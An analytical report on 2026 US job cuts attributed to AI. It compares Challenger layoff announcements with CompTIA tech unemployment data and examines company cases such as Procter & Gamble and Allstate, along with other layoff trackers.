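Challenger also counts employers' announced hiring plans. Technology companies announced plans for 250 hires in the first quarter of 2026, none of them in January, compared with 4,510 a year earlier. In the 2026 quarter, they announced about 208 job cuts for every planned hire.

The ratio greatly exaggerates the imbalance between hiring and firing. A company that eliminates thousands of jobs usually has to disclose the cuts, but it can fill vacancies one at a time without announcing a plan. Amazon told its staff in January that it would keep hiring but gave no number for Challenger to count.

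Hiring plans picked up later in the year. Technology companies had announced 19,751 hires through August, more than any other industry and up from 5,570 in the same months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026). The sector announced about eight cuts for each planned hire over those months, compared with 18 a year earlier, so by that measure its outlook had improved even though its job cuts were up 52%. Andy Challenger cautioned that employers did not seem to be filling the new positions quickly.

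Technology companies announced 258,599 planned hires in 2025, but most were probably for temporary jobs in warehouses and delivery, so the total is a poor guide to hiring in the rest of 2026. The companies announced 253,029 of these hires after August. Employers in all industries together announced too few in September, November and December to account for that many, so at least 116,000 of the technology hires must have been announced in October, when companies recruit for the holidays. The most likely explanation is seasonal work at Amazon, whose job cuts Challenger also seems to count under Technology.

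## Technology unemployment in March 2026

The unemployment rate for technology occupations was 3.9% in March 2026, according to CompTIA (2026), a company that trains and certifies IT workers and analyzes Bureau of Labor Statistics data every month. It had been 3.8% in February, according to CompTIA's *Modest job growth, signs of future hiring intent*. The trade news site Channel Dive reported that the rate fell to 3.5% in April, while the national rate stayed at 4.3%.

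In March 2025, the unemployment rate for tech workers was 3.1%, against 4.2% nationally, according to CompTIA's *Tech employment slides for the month; future hiring intent holds steady*. Over the following year, the tech rate rose by 0.8 points and the national rate by 0.1. The tech rate had already reached 4% in November 2025, when the national rate was 4.6%, according to CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring*.

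### Technology occupations and technology companies

Technology occupations are technical jobs, such as software developer or network administrator, in any industry, so they include programmers at banks but not sales managers at Dell. The government classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the tech unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people who last worked in a tech job, divided by that number plus the number of people who now have a tech job.

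Challenger's technology cuts cover a different group, since they seem to include a software company's recruiters but not a bank's programmers.

CompTIA also publishes employment figures for technology companies, which include all their staff. According to CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* (2026), the occupational figures come from a government survey of households and are not seasonally adjusted, while the company figures come from a government survey of employers' payrolls and are adjusted. CompTIA counts telecommunications and the manufacture of computers and chips as part of the technology industry.

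Employment in tech occupations fell by 118,000 in March, and technology companies' payrolls shrank by about 15,000, including 13,200 in IT services and custom software. The payroll decline is close to the 18,720 technology cuts and 15,341 AI-attributed cuts announced that month, but this is probably a coincidence. Payroll changes reflect all hiring and departures, and many of the announced cuts took place in other months.

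### How far to trust one month

The drop of 118,000 is more than six times the number of technology cuts announced in March, but it probably doesn't mean that tech workers were losing jobs on a scale the announcements had missed. CompTIA's *New tech job postings hit three-year high* reported that tech occupations gained 260,000 workers in April, even though technology companies announced far more cuts that month than in March. Employers are unlikely to have shed 2% of the country's tech workers in one month and hired more than twice as many the next.

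The household survey is too small to measure such changes well. It reaches about 60,000 households a month, and tech workers make up between 3% and 4% of the labor force, so the tech unemployment rate is probably based on about 2,000 people, fewer than 100 of them unemployed. By a rough calculation, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. Two or three people's answers could account for the rise from 3.8% to 3.9%, and even the 0.8-point rise over the year could be partly chance.

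CompTIA warns about this volatility in its releases and advises looking at longer trends. After an estimated gain of 247,000 tech workers in August 2025, CompTIA (2025) wrote that such swings would "inevitably smooth out".

The payroll figures are steadier, but the government revises them. CompTIA first reported that technology companies added 1,571 jobs in May 2025. A month later, the revised gain was 7,600, according to HRTech Cube's *Tech Hiring Beats Expectations, Says CompTIA Jobs Report*. The March 2026 decline of 15,000 is also a first estimate.

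CompTIA's employment counts for 2025 and 2026 are also hard to compare. CompTIA counted more than 6.6 million people in tech occupations in November 2025 but only 5.9 million in May 2026, although the monthly changes it published from February to May add up to a gain of 271,000. The most likely explanation is that the population estimates or the list of occupations changed. If the list changed, the unemployment rates for March 2025 and March 2026 do not cover quite the same jobs.

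### What 15,341 layoffs would do to the rate

March's 15,341 AI-attributed cuts would have had close to their largest possible direct effect on the tech unemployment rate if they had all fallen on people in US tech occupations and taken effect at once, and if everyone who lost a job was still looking for work.

The calculation needs the number of tech workers in March. CompTIA's *Tech hiring lifts national job growth, demonstrates rising demand for tech talent* gives 5.9 million for May, after a gain of 69,000 that month. Subtracting the gains of April and May leaves:

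5,900,000 − 69,000 − 260,000 = 5,571,000 employed in March

With an unemployment rate of 3.9%, about 226,000 more people were unemployed, for a total tech labor force of about 5,797,000. The layoffs would move 15,341 people from employed to unemployed without changing that total:

(226,000 + 15,341) ÷ 5,797,000 = 4.16%

The rate would rise by about a quarter of a point, from 3.9% to 4.2%. With the older, larger count of 6.6 million tech workers, the increase would be 0.22 points. Both increases are well within the survey's margin of error. The rate fell by more than that in April, and again in May.

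The actual effect was almost certainly much smaller. The AI total probably includes 11,000 cuts at Dell, but those positions were gone by January 30, and some were abroad. The other 4,341 cuts would have raised the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even if they had all affected American tech workers.

The same arithmetic helps explain the small rise in March. From February to March, the number of employed tech workers fell by 118,000, but the number unemployed stayed at roughly 225,000. The rate rose because those 225,000 people were a slightly larger share of a smaller labor force. If all 118,000 had been counted as unemployed, the rate would have risen by about two percentage points.

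Technology companies announced about 97,000 more cuts from April to July, but the official unemployment rate for tech workers fell from 3.9% to 2.8%. It would have risen to about 5.6% if every cut had put an American tech worker out of a job and none of those workers had found another.

### Why announcements and unemployment diverge

Timing is part of the explanation. An employee who gets 60 days' notice in March is still employed until May. Someone with several months of severance pay may take a break before looking for work, and would not count as unemployed until they start looking. When cuts are taken from an annual filing, like Dell's, the people who lost their jobs may already have found new ones.

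The payroll data for August may show such a delay. Technology companies announced only 6,103 cuts that month, but their payrolls shrank by about 14,700 jobs. CompTIA suggested that recent layoffs at US-based technology firms could be the reason, according to HR Dive. If the companies gave two months' notice, the 38,242 cuts announced in May would have taken effect around then.

Many announced cuts do not leave an American tech worker unemployed, because the jobs are abroad, vacant, eliminated through attrition, or held by people outside tech occupations. For example, if Dell's sales and administrative staff became unemployed, they would raise the unemployment rates for sales and administrative occupations, not the rate for tech occupations.

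Tech workers who lose their jobs can often find work in other industries. In March, employers had more than 537,000 tech job postings open, 9.7% more than in February, with increases of 27% in retail and 19% in finance and insurance. Employers can leave postings up for months without filling them, but the August employment figures are consistent with this pattern. Tech occupations gained 86,000 workers across the economy while technology companies were shrinking. Seth Robinson, vice president for industry research at CompTIA, had said in its *Tech hiring momentum continues as tech occupations and new job postings increase* that employers in other industries were moving from AI experiments to implementation even as some technology companies announced layoffs.

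These are net figures, so they do not show what happened to the people who were laid off. If a bank hires a cybersecurity engineer, that can offset the loss of a web designer's job at Block in the totals, even if the designer is still out of work. If the designer takes a job in a shop, the survey counts the designer as a shop worker, and the tech unemployment rate does not rise. It also does not rise if the designer goes back to school, retires or stops looking for work.

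The tech unemployment rate can fall when people leave the field. In July, CompTIA's *Technology sector adds jobs as employer demand for tech talent remains strong* (2026) reported 26,000 fewer people in tech occupations, yet the unemployment rate fell from 2.9% to 2.8%. The number of unemployed tech workers must therefore have fallen too, so the people who lost or left tech jobs had mostly moved into other occupations or out of the labor force. A change of this size could also be sampling noise.

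The most serious gap in these figures is people who never get a tech job. If a company used to hire 500 computer science graduates a year and now hires none, it has laid nobody off and may have no job cuts to announce. The graduates don't raise the tech unemployment rate either, because unemployed people are classified by their last occupation. Someone who has never worked has none, and someone who has only waited tables counts as a waiter. Only 20% of the tech postings in March asked for three years of experience or less, though many postings specified no level. The tech unemployment rate could therefore be low even if AI is making it harder to start a career, a possibility that researchers have studied using payroll records of young workers.

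### The rate later in 2026

The tech unemployment rate fell every month from April to July. The figures are not seasonally adjusted, so the best comparison is with the same month a year earlier. The 2025 rates for June and July come from CompTIA's *Latest tech employment data elicits more questions while answer clarity remains elusive* (2025).

| Month | Tech unemployment rate, 2025 | Tech unemployment rate, 2026 | Change in tech occupation employment, 2026 | Change in technology company employment, 2026 | Announced technology cuts, 2026 |
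|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.1% | 3.9% | −118,000 | −15,000 | 18,720 |
| April | 3.5% | 3.5% | +260,000 | −6,300 | 33,361 |
| May | 3.4% | 3.1% | +69,000 | +6,800 | 38,242 |
| June | 2.8% | 2.9% | +47,000 | −900 | 15,503 |
| July | 2.9% | 2.8% | −26,000 | +3,700 | 9,867 |

The gap of 0.8 points in March was gone by April, and in the next three months the unemployment rate was within 0.3 points of its 2025 level. Some of the fall from March to July was probably seasonal, since the rate also fell between spring and summer in 2025. By this measure, the tech labor market in mid-2026 looked about as healthy as it had a year earlier.

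Announced job cuts and unemployment moved in opposite directions most clearly in May. Technology cuts were the highest in two years and AI-attributed cuts were the highest on record, but the tech unemployment rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. CIO Dive, another trade news site, noted that tech hiring rose that month despite the spike in layoffs.

Technology companies lost an estimated 20,155 jobs in January, most of them in telecommunications, according to CompTIA's *Job postings for future hiring a positive* (2026). First estimates for January to August show a net loss of about 41,500 jobs, a little under 1% of the industry's workforce of more than 5.2 million. Over the same months, the sector announced 155,126 cuts, almost four times as many. The two totals cover different sets of companies, and new hiring reduces the net loss, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many announced cuts took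 place.

Hiring recovered somewhat in the autumn. In October, technology companies added 7,200 jobs and tech occupations gained 26,000 workers, according to a CompTIA release carried by Targeted News Service. Employers kept adding tech workers in November, according to CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), although AI-attributed cuts jumped to 20,992 that month. The wider job market was weaker. Employers across the economy cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but the national unemployment rate fell to 4%.

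## What employers may mean when they cite AI

An employer that cites AI for a job cut may mean that software now does the work. It may also mean that it needs the money it spent on salaries to pay for AI, or that it expects AI to do the work in a few years. Or it may have decided on the cut for another reason and cited AI because that sounded better.

Challenger would file all of these cuts under Artificial Intelligence, but they have different consequences for workers. A job that software has taken over is unlikely to come back. A company that cut jobs to pay for data centers could start hiring again once the spending slows, and one whose managers overestimated what AI will do may have to rehire.

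### AI already does the work

Some chief executives say outright that AI is doing work their employees used to do. *The unexpected 92,000 drop in payrolls*, a Fortune article (Tully, 2026), reports that after layoffs at the software company Salesforce, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI was already doing half of the company's work. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said when announcing cuts there that AI "flattens the hiring curve".

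Benioff's figure depends on how Salesforce measures work. Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 questions, and AI answers the 500 easy ones, which used to take people three minutes each. The staff answer the other 500, which take 27 minutes each. AI handles half the questions but saves only a tenth of the staff's hours. Salesforce also sells AI tools, so Benioff has a commercial reason to make them sound capable. Kurtz's remark is about hiring more slowly, which a company can do without dismissing anyone.

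Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle Callaghan, which manages $25 billion for charities and colleges, doubts that AI is replacing people at all. He told Fortune that his firm had bought five AI products in six months without losing any jobs to them. A worker does a hundred things in a day, he said, and AI takes over only some of them. His programmers still have to debug the code it writes.

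Conger may be right about individual jobs, but a company can need fewer people even if AI can't do any one job completely. Suppose 100 people each spend 30% of their time on paperwork that AI can now handle. If the company can share out the remaining tasks, 70 people could do them. If checking the AI's output takes another ten people, it needs 80. If its lower costs bring in 25% more business, it needs 100 again. The same software could lead to 30 job cuts, 20 or none, depending on how much checking its output needs and how much demand grows.

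So even good evidence that an AI system works doesn't show that it caused a layoff. Conger was also speaking in March 2026, and only about his own small firm. By November, AI was answering customers' calls at the insurer Allstate, and the larger scale makes this stronger evidence than his account.

### Wages pay for AI investment

People can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it doesn't do their work. According to CME Group, Andy Challenger said of April's cuts that AI was replacing the money for the roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves.

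The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI to reach $2.5 trillion in 2026, up 44% in a year, and companies have to find the money for it. Tully reports that Carl Eschenbach, as chief executive of the software company Workday, said it had to cut 8.5% of its staff to prioritize AI investment and free up resources. Conger thinks this is common among companies that spend heavily on AI, where "job cuts are funding AI expenditures".

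The savings may be small compared with the spending, though. Amazon's capital spending was $133 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 the company planned to raise it to $200 billion. If each of the 30,000 jobs it cut between October and January cost $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, the cuts would save $6 billion a year. That is about 9% of the $67 billion increase, some of which will go to things other than AI.

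The savings offset a larger share of the spending in Amazon's reported profit, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. If the equipment lasts six years, the extra $67 billion would reduce profit by about $11 billion a year, and the job cuts would make up for more than half of that. So a company worried about its profits has a much stronger reason to cut jobs than one that is short of cash.

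But it is hard to prove that the savings from job cuts paid for a particular data center. A company can also fund one by borrowing or paying smaller dividends, and it can describe almost any saving as money for its priorities. Eschenbach's statement is better evidence than the Amazon arithmetic because he made the connection himself, but he may have named the most appealing use for money he wanted to save anyway.

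Companies that just buy AI software need the money less. Conger's firm bought its five products without laying anyone off, and most companies could probably pay for a few subscriptions without layoffs.

### Managers expect future gains

A manager can cut a job because they expect AI to do it soon, and turn out to be wrong. Jack Dorsey's claim that a much smaller Block could do more was partly a prediction of this kind, because he based it on tools the company was still building.

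Andy Challenger has described something similar across many companies. In June 2026, commenting on May's cuts, he said employers were restructuring aggressively "as they reposition for an AI-driven economy", according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In December he said companies outside technology were tying AI and automation to "long-term plans for how the work gets done", Inland News Today reported. Such plans are forecasts, even if companies already use some of the software.

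Cutting jobs early can make sense for a company that expects to need fewer people in two years. If it stops replacing people who leave now, it can avoid dismissing others later. Some managers may also think that teams will learn to use AI tools only once they are short of staff.

Suppose a company can cut 100 jobs, each costing $100,000 a year, either now or in a year. Cutting now saves an extra $10 million. If the AI isn't ready, the company loses $25 million in missed sales and rehiring costs, for a net loss of $15 million. With these invented numbers, cutting now saves money on average if the AI has more than a 60% chance of being ready. A manager who puts the chance at 70% would go ahead, knowing there was a 30% risk of having to reverse the cuts.

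That manager would be sincere in citing AI, and the cut would not have happened without AI. But nobody could point to a task that AI had taken over by the time of the announcement. Executives are also prone to overconfidence, because they hear a lot about what AI will do and their competitors are making the same bet.

Conger accepts that nobody yet knows whether AI will let companies operate with far fewer employees. Tully concludes from their conversation that some layoffs are a bet on future technology, and that American workers may be bearing the consequences.

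### AI washing

In the clearest cases of AI washing, a company would have made the same cuts at the same time without AI. The actual reason may be that it hired too many people, lost customers or came under pressure from shareholders. Its claims about using AI may still be true, since a company can use AI heavily and cut staff for another reason.

Conger calls Block an example. Like the Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder, he blames over-hiring for the company's job cuts, and he describes AI as "an excuse for the inevitable".

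He also includes Block among the companies that are cutting jobs to fund AI, which doesn't fit well with the idea that its layoffs were inevitable. If they were, Block would have made them whatever it planned to do with the money. It may have spent the savings on AI afterwards, but over-hiring would still have been the cause of the layoffs.

When an overstaffed company finally makes cuts because a new AI tool arrives, AI may have affected the timing more than the number of jobs lost. Calling this AI washing seems too harsh, but saying that AI replaced those workers also seems inaccurate.

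The term also doesn't cover mistakes by the people who count layoffs. If Challenger counted Dell's cuts under AI in March, as seems likely, that was Challenger's decision, because Dell had not blamed AI in its annual filing.

### Reasons to name AI and reasons to hide it

In August 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Andy Challenger said that blaming AI for layoffs can please investors but put off staff and job applicants. He said this was why companies had shifted toward blaming AI. But because these effects are opposing, they explain the shift only if investors' approval had come to matter more to companies, or employees' disapproval less. Hiring was slow for much of 2026, so employers may have worried less about putting off applicants.

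Investors might approve of layoffs blamed on AI because they suggest that a company can earn more with fewer people, whereas layoffs blamed on weak sales suggest that it is in trouble. When Andy Challenger mentioned the cuts at Procter & Gamble and Allstate on the radio program *Marketplace Morning Report*, *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026), from the investment site 24/7 Wall St., described AI in its summary for shareholders as now "a margin lever" at older companies, meaning a way to raise profit on each sale.

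The reward isn't guaranteed, however. Block's shares jumped by more than 20%, but Procter & Gamble's hardly seem to have moved. They reached a 12-month high on November 25, six days after the company announced its plan, only 0.05% above a high they had set three days before the announcement. This is weak evidence, because other news could have moved the shares in either direction.

An employer's main reason not to mention AI is how employees may react. People who think AI will take their jobs may leave, and the most skilled can leave most easily. Those who stay may be less willing to help train an AI system or point out its mistakes. An employer with a union may also have to negotiate over AI, as the nurses at Montefiore said their contract required.

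Companies may hide AI's role in job cuts as well as exaggerate it. A hospital can call an AI-related layoff a reorganization, and a company that stops hiring junior staff because of AI doesn't have to announce it.

Andy Challenger was discussing cuts that companies had blamed on mergers and bankruptcies when he mentioned an "AI-driven economy." Merger cuts had reached 11,989 in the first five months of the year, up from 1,889 a year earlier. If he is right that AI was behind some of these deals, it contributed to layoffs that his firm listed under reasons other than AI. But he didn't name any of the companies, and mergers can increase for other reasons, such as cheaper borrowing.

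Whether employers overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts probably depends on their incentives. A listed software company with no union has a lot to gain from citing AI and not much to lose, while the opposite is true of a hospital with no shareholders and a strong nurses' union. That difference alone would make AI look like a bigger cause of job cuts in technology than in health care, even if it had the same effect in both.

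### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

In November, AI-attributed cuts rose from 1,265 to 20,992, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of the increase. Challenger seems to have counted 10,400 to 15,600 cuts at the company. If it attributed them all to AI, they would make up half to three quarters of the month's AI total.

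Challenger probably attributed Procter & Gamble's job cuts to AI. At least 14,043 of November's AI-attributed cuts were outside technology, and Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers were the ones citing AI. If the firm counted 15,600 cuts at Procter & Gamble but listed them under another reason, other consumer products companies and the whole insurance industry could have supplied at most 6,918 of the 14,043. The remaining 7,125 would have had to come from industries Andy Challenger didn't mention.

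Luc Reynaert, Procter & Gamble's chief product supply officer, presented a plan to cut 20% to 30% of product-supply jobs by 2030 at an investor day on November 19. According to *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026), the company has not said which plants, countries or types of job the cuts will affect, or how it will count contractors.

Some of the automation is already under way. Morningstar reports that Procter & Gamble has been working on its supply chain for several years under a program called Supply 3.0. The company says it is automating processes that used to pass through several people and building an "intelligent, self-orchestrating" supply network to detect changes in demand as they happen.

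Not all of that is AI. A machine that stacks boxes on pallets can replace a worker without using AI, and Challenger has a separate label for automation. The clearest mention of AI in Sellers's account of the investor day came on a different topic, when chief executive Shailesh Jejurikar pointed to a database of 10 million consumer profiles and a growing use of AI to speed up processes. Challenger may have taken "automation" to include AI, or Procter & Gamble may have made the connection to AI elsewhere.

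Expected gains best explain the size and date of the target. Managers can't know in 2026 exactly what machines will be able to do in 2030, and Reynaert said the plan's success would depend heavily on whether employees have the skills to expand the automation and improve it. If the automation works, it may be doing these jobs by the time they disappear. Challenger counts cuts when companies announce them, so it would have recorded these cuts years before anyone could tell whether the forecast behind them was right.

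Procter & Gamble is probably not cutting jobs mainly to pay for AI. The cuts are part of an effort to save up to $10 billion over four fiscal years. Andre Schulten, the chief financial officer, said the main aim was to reinvest the money so that the company could grow faster than its market. That could include spending on automation, but also on advertising or new products.

Rising costs are a more serious rival explanation. Procter & Gamble expects higher commodity costs to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2027. Brian Jacobsen, an economic strategist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the $10 billion would be new efficiency and how much would just offset more expensive energy and freight. The company had announced up to 7,000 cuts to non-manufacturing jobs in June 2025, so it was already looking for savings well before this plan.

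Weak demand is less likely to be the reason. Sales rose 4% in the three months to the end of September, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, according to trend.at.

The company expects $1.8 billion in annual supply-chain savings by the end of the decade, partly from the smaller workforce. If each job costs an average of $60,000 a year worldwide, also a guess, cutting 10,400 to 15,600 of them would save roughly $620 million to $940 million a year, or about a third to a half of the target. The rest would have to come from sources such as cheaper materials, less waste and better use of trucks, so the plan looks like a broad cost-cutting program with automation as a large part.

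Shrinking the workforce by 20% to 30% over four years may not require many layoffs either. It means a fall of about 5.4% to 8.5% a year. If that many people retire or quit each year and the company can manage without replacing them, it could reach the target through attrition alone. But people won't leave exactly where the new machines arrive, so some dismissals are likely.

### Allstate's efficiency program

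Allstate is harder to assess because there is no figure for its cuts. 中财网 reports that the insurer is pursuing an AI efficiency program and plans to reduce its staff, but doesn't give a date. Insurance companies announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry and slightly more than the 5,459 in November 2008. If Challenger included Allstate's cuts in that total, they numbered at most 5,711.

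The evidence that AI is already doing some of the work is stronger at Allstate than at Procter & Gamble. Allstate's customer service agent, Ask Allstate, handles a variety of inquiries, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*. The company's chief executive, Tom Wilson, said in November that it had expanded its AI platform, ALLIE, "to handle millions of service calls", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026).

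Millions of calls may represent fewer jobs than it seems. If a call takes ten minutes and an employee spends 1,500 hours a year on the phone, a million calls a year is the work of about 111 people. At that rate, AI would have to handle 45 million calls a year to replace 5,000 employees. Wilson didn't say how many calls ALLIE completes without human help, or how long they last.

Allstate plans to launch another part of the program, a personal assistant that would handle transactions for customers, in early 2027. Wilson said the company was still testing its algorithms. Any job cuts that depend on this assistant would be based on expected gains, even if the service calls are already saving labor.

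Allstate's net income also fell by nearly 45% in the third quarter, just before the November count, because of higher catastrophe losses, according to the headline and summary of Hemenway (2026), *Allstate Q3 Net Income Drops About 45% on Higher Catastrophe Losses*. A fall like that puts pressure on managers to save money, and AI would be a more attractive explanation for job cuts than storms.

But the AI program came before the bad quarter. A year earlier, on its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Allstate told investors that it was building ALLIE, that its AI agents were "like employees", and that they would lower costs, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. So Allstate didn't invent the AI explanation afterwards, although lower profits may have made the cuts larger or brought them forward. Catastrophe losses rise and fall from year to year, so they are a poor reason to shrink a workforce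 permanently.

In August 2026, Allstate (2026) announced a new training campus for its 23,000 claims professionals. A company would be unlikely to do this if it expected to replace most of them soon, but it could still plan to employ fewer of them or cut call center staff. Allstate would need to show how much it spends on AI, and whether that spending led to a savings target, to establish whether it is cutting jobs to pay for AI. Wilson's remarks about ALLIE provide little evidence on this because they are about what it can do for customers and costs.

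Allstate may be cutting some jobs because AI has replaced the workers and others because it expects gains from AI. The proportions depend on which jobs it cuts. If most are in customer service, AI may have already taken over much of the work. If they are spread across the company, either the plan depends on tools that are not ready or Allstate is cutting costs for other reasons.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

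Companies have most of the evidence that could settle these questions but rarely publish it. The most useful documents would be those managers wrote before announcing the job cuts, when they had less reason to worry about how the explanation would sound.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Logs of AI completing the tasks before the cut, with little human correction | New contractors or staff abroad doing the same tasks |
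| Wages pay for AI investment | A budget that sets a target for job cuts to cover AI spending | Managers keep the same target after cancelling the AI spending |
| Managers expect future gains | A forecast of which tasks AI will take over, and when | No estimate of AI's effect on the jobs in question |
| AI washing | A plan for the same cuts from before managers considered AI | Managers drop the cuts when the AI project fails |

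More than one row can apply to the same layoff. A manager might want to cut 200 jobs because costs are too high, find that AI can do the work of another 50 people, and then cut 250. The planning documents could list the two reasons separately, but the public announcement would probably give only the total and one explanation.

Comparing similar offices could also help. Suppose an insurer has two call centers with 200 employees each and introduces AI at one in January and at the other in July. By the end of June, the first has 150 employees and the second has 180, and both still handle as many customers as before. Cost-cutting presumably explains the 20 jobs lost at the center without AI, so AI would explain about 30 of the 50 lost at the other.

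Even that comparison could be misleading. The company might have started with the center it already planned to shrink. Managers at the second center might have left vacancies unfilled because they knew AI was coming in July, in which case some of the 20 jobs lost there were due to AI too.

Interviews with executives are easier to arrange but less reliable. An executive may sincerely remember a decision as being about AI because that was how the company explained it. It would help to ask when the system started handling the work and when managers settled on the number of cuts, and to check the answers against company records.

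Outsiders usually have to rely on what the employer announces. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Lightcast, a labor market analytics company, that an employer's plan must name the work AI changes. Allstate has named some of its service calls but hasn't linked them to a specific number of jobs. Procter & Gamble has named a department and a percentage, and could make its claim much easier to check by publishing the tasks it expects to automate at each plant.

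## Other counts of AI layoffs

Other organizations have counted AI layoffs. Some use company announcements, as Challenger does, while New York State asks employers directly. Their counts range from none in New York to more than 170,000 worldwide in about nine months of 2026.

### Goldman Sachs's 208,000

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs have counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, including only those that companies announced and blamed on AI.

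That rule is almost the same as Challenger's. According to 中财网, Challenger had attributed 214,218 cuts to AI by the end of November, 20,992 of them in that month. Subtracting November leaves 193,226 for the period Goldman covers, so Goldman's total is about 14,800, or 8%, higher.

Goldman probably uses Challenger's data for much of its count. Its series starts in May 2023, the month Challenger introduced the AI category. Goldman's figure for October 2026 is about 1,200 layoffs, and Challenger's is 1,265. According to Allwork.Space's *AI-Driven Job Losses Accelerate* (2026), Goldman also said that AI accounted for 7% of planned layoffs in January 2026. The share in Challenger's figures for that month is the same.

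In *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market* (2025), Goldman Sachs economists used Challenger's data on announced layoffs to judge whether layoffs were rising, and checked the result with one announcement of warehouse layoffs left out.

But Goldman can't have just copied Challenger's AI column, because the totals differ. Adding the 20,219 cuts from 2025 that Challenger labeled "possibly AI" doesn't explain the difference, because it gives 213,445, about 5,400 more than Goldman's total. Goldman may have added announcements from elsewhere or reclassified some of Challenger's.

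If the two counts share most of their data, Goldman's does little to verify Challenger's. For example, any mistake in how Challenger classified Dell's 11,000 cuts could be in both.

Goldman has also looked at what executives tell investors. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covers an analysis of earnings calls in which just over 15% of the layoffs discussed were related to AI. Only listed companies hold these calls, and executives largely choose what to bring up. By the third quarter of 2026, among information technology companies in the Russell 3000 (a broad index of US shares) that had reported results, more than half had mentioned AI and labor together on their calls. This figure counts any such mention, so it may include companies that were talking about hiring.

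### Trackers built from the news

Several websites keep lists of AI layoffs. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), on Programs.com, a site about degree programs, is one of the more detailed. Duarte searched company disclosures, earnings calls and news reports for layoffs where the company directly named AI or automation as a cause. The list covers companies worldwide.

| Year of announcement | Duarte | Challenger's AI-attributed cuts | Duarte's total relative to Challenger's |
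|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42,698 | 12,742 | 3.4 times |
| 2025 | 150,606 | 54,836 | 2.7 times |
| 2026, to about the end of September | 172,871 | 120,136 | 1.4 times |

Duarte labels the last figure January to October, but last updated the page on October 2.

A few very large employers account for much of the difference. Duarte's 2024 total comes from eight companies, and two of them, Citigroup with 20,000 cuts and Dell with 12,500, make up three quarters of it. Citigroup's number was a target for future cuts, and Duarte counts all of it in the year it was announced. That number is larger than Challenger's AI total for all of 2024, so Challenger can't have attributed all of Citigroup's cuts to AI.

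Duarte also includes both of Amazon's recent rounds, 30,000 cuts in all, because Beth Galetti had cited advances in AI as one reason the company could operate with fewer people. The tracker includes cuts when AI is one reason among several, but Challenger picks a main reason and listed at least part of the January round under something other than AI.

Some entries don't seem to meet even the looser rule. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, is listed with 1,700 cuts, but its entry includes only the company's record orders from the AI boom and a quote from its finance chief about making changes "at a moment of strength". Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, said it was letting go of people it saw no viable way to retrain. Those 11,000 people may have lost their jobs because of AI, but they may have been replaced by workers with different skills.

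Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) is stricter on paper, because it requires the company itself to tie the cuts to AI. It lists 21,000 cuts at Oracle in March 2026. Challenger can't have counted all of these in March, because its total for the entire technology sector was 18,720. Adding 21,000 Oracle cuts to that month's AI category would have raised it to 36,341, or about 45% of the new total. The March figure is therefore lower because Oracle's total is missing and higher because of Dell's annual filing.

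The lists fill in some details that Challenger leaves out. Duarte reports that Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its staff, in March 2026, and the company linked the cuts to the "AI era". If Challenger counts Atlassian, which is Australian, those cuts could be part of the 4,341 that remain in March's AI total after subtracting Dell's.

Monthly and yearly totals are harder to get from Founder Reports. It lists 23,000 cuts at Microsoft over 2025 and 2026, and 32,000 at UPS over 2024 and 2025, without dividing them by year. PayPal's 4,760 cuts are for "2026 and beyond". But the list does note that the payments company Klarna reversed course in 2025 after cutting 700 jobs, a reversal that Challenger's cumulative total would not reflect.

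News agencies also use different criteria for what they count. A Reuters list that Allwork.Space carried in February 2026 includes up to 166 layoffs at Agora, a Polish media group that was restructuring to improve its digital business. Challenger would leave Agora out because it is not based in the United States.

Layoffs.fyi, probably the best-known layoff tracker, mainly counts layoffs at technology companies around the world, whatever the reason. Its total can therefore be much higher than Challenger's AI figure even if both are accurate, and it misses AI-related cuts at most insurers, banks and hospitals.

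All of these lists depend on press coverage, so they are most likely to include cuts at well-known companies. More than 60% of the people in Duarte's count worked for employers with at least 100,000 staff. The 2026 total comes from 37 companies, an average of about 4,700 cuts each.

### New York's question on layoff notices

In January 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information from companies that file WARN notices. In March, the department added a question to the form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to the National Law Review. An employer that ticks the box has to name the technology responsible.

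More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in a little over a year, and none of them ticked the box. Any company that had publicly attributed layoffs to AI before filing during that time either gave the state a different reason or left AI out.

A layoff should qualify more easily under New York's question than under Challenger's test, because technology only has to have contributed to it and doesn't have to be AI. New York also requires notices in more cases than federal law does. *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, explains that the state law covers employers with 50 or more workers and layoffs of as few as 25. Employers must file the notice at least 90 days before a mass layoff or closure.

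 The business magazine Entrepreneur, which gives that deadline, reported that New York was the first state to ask about AI in this way.

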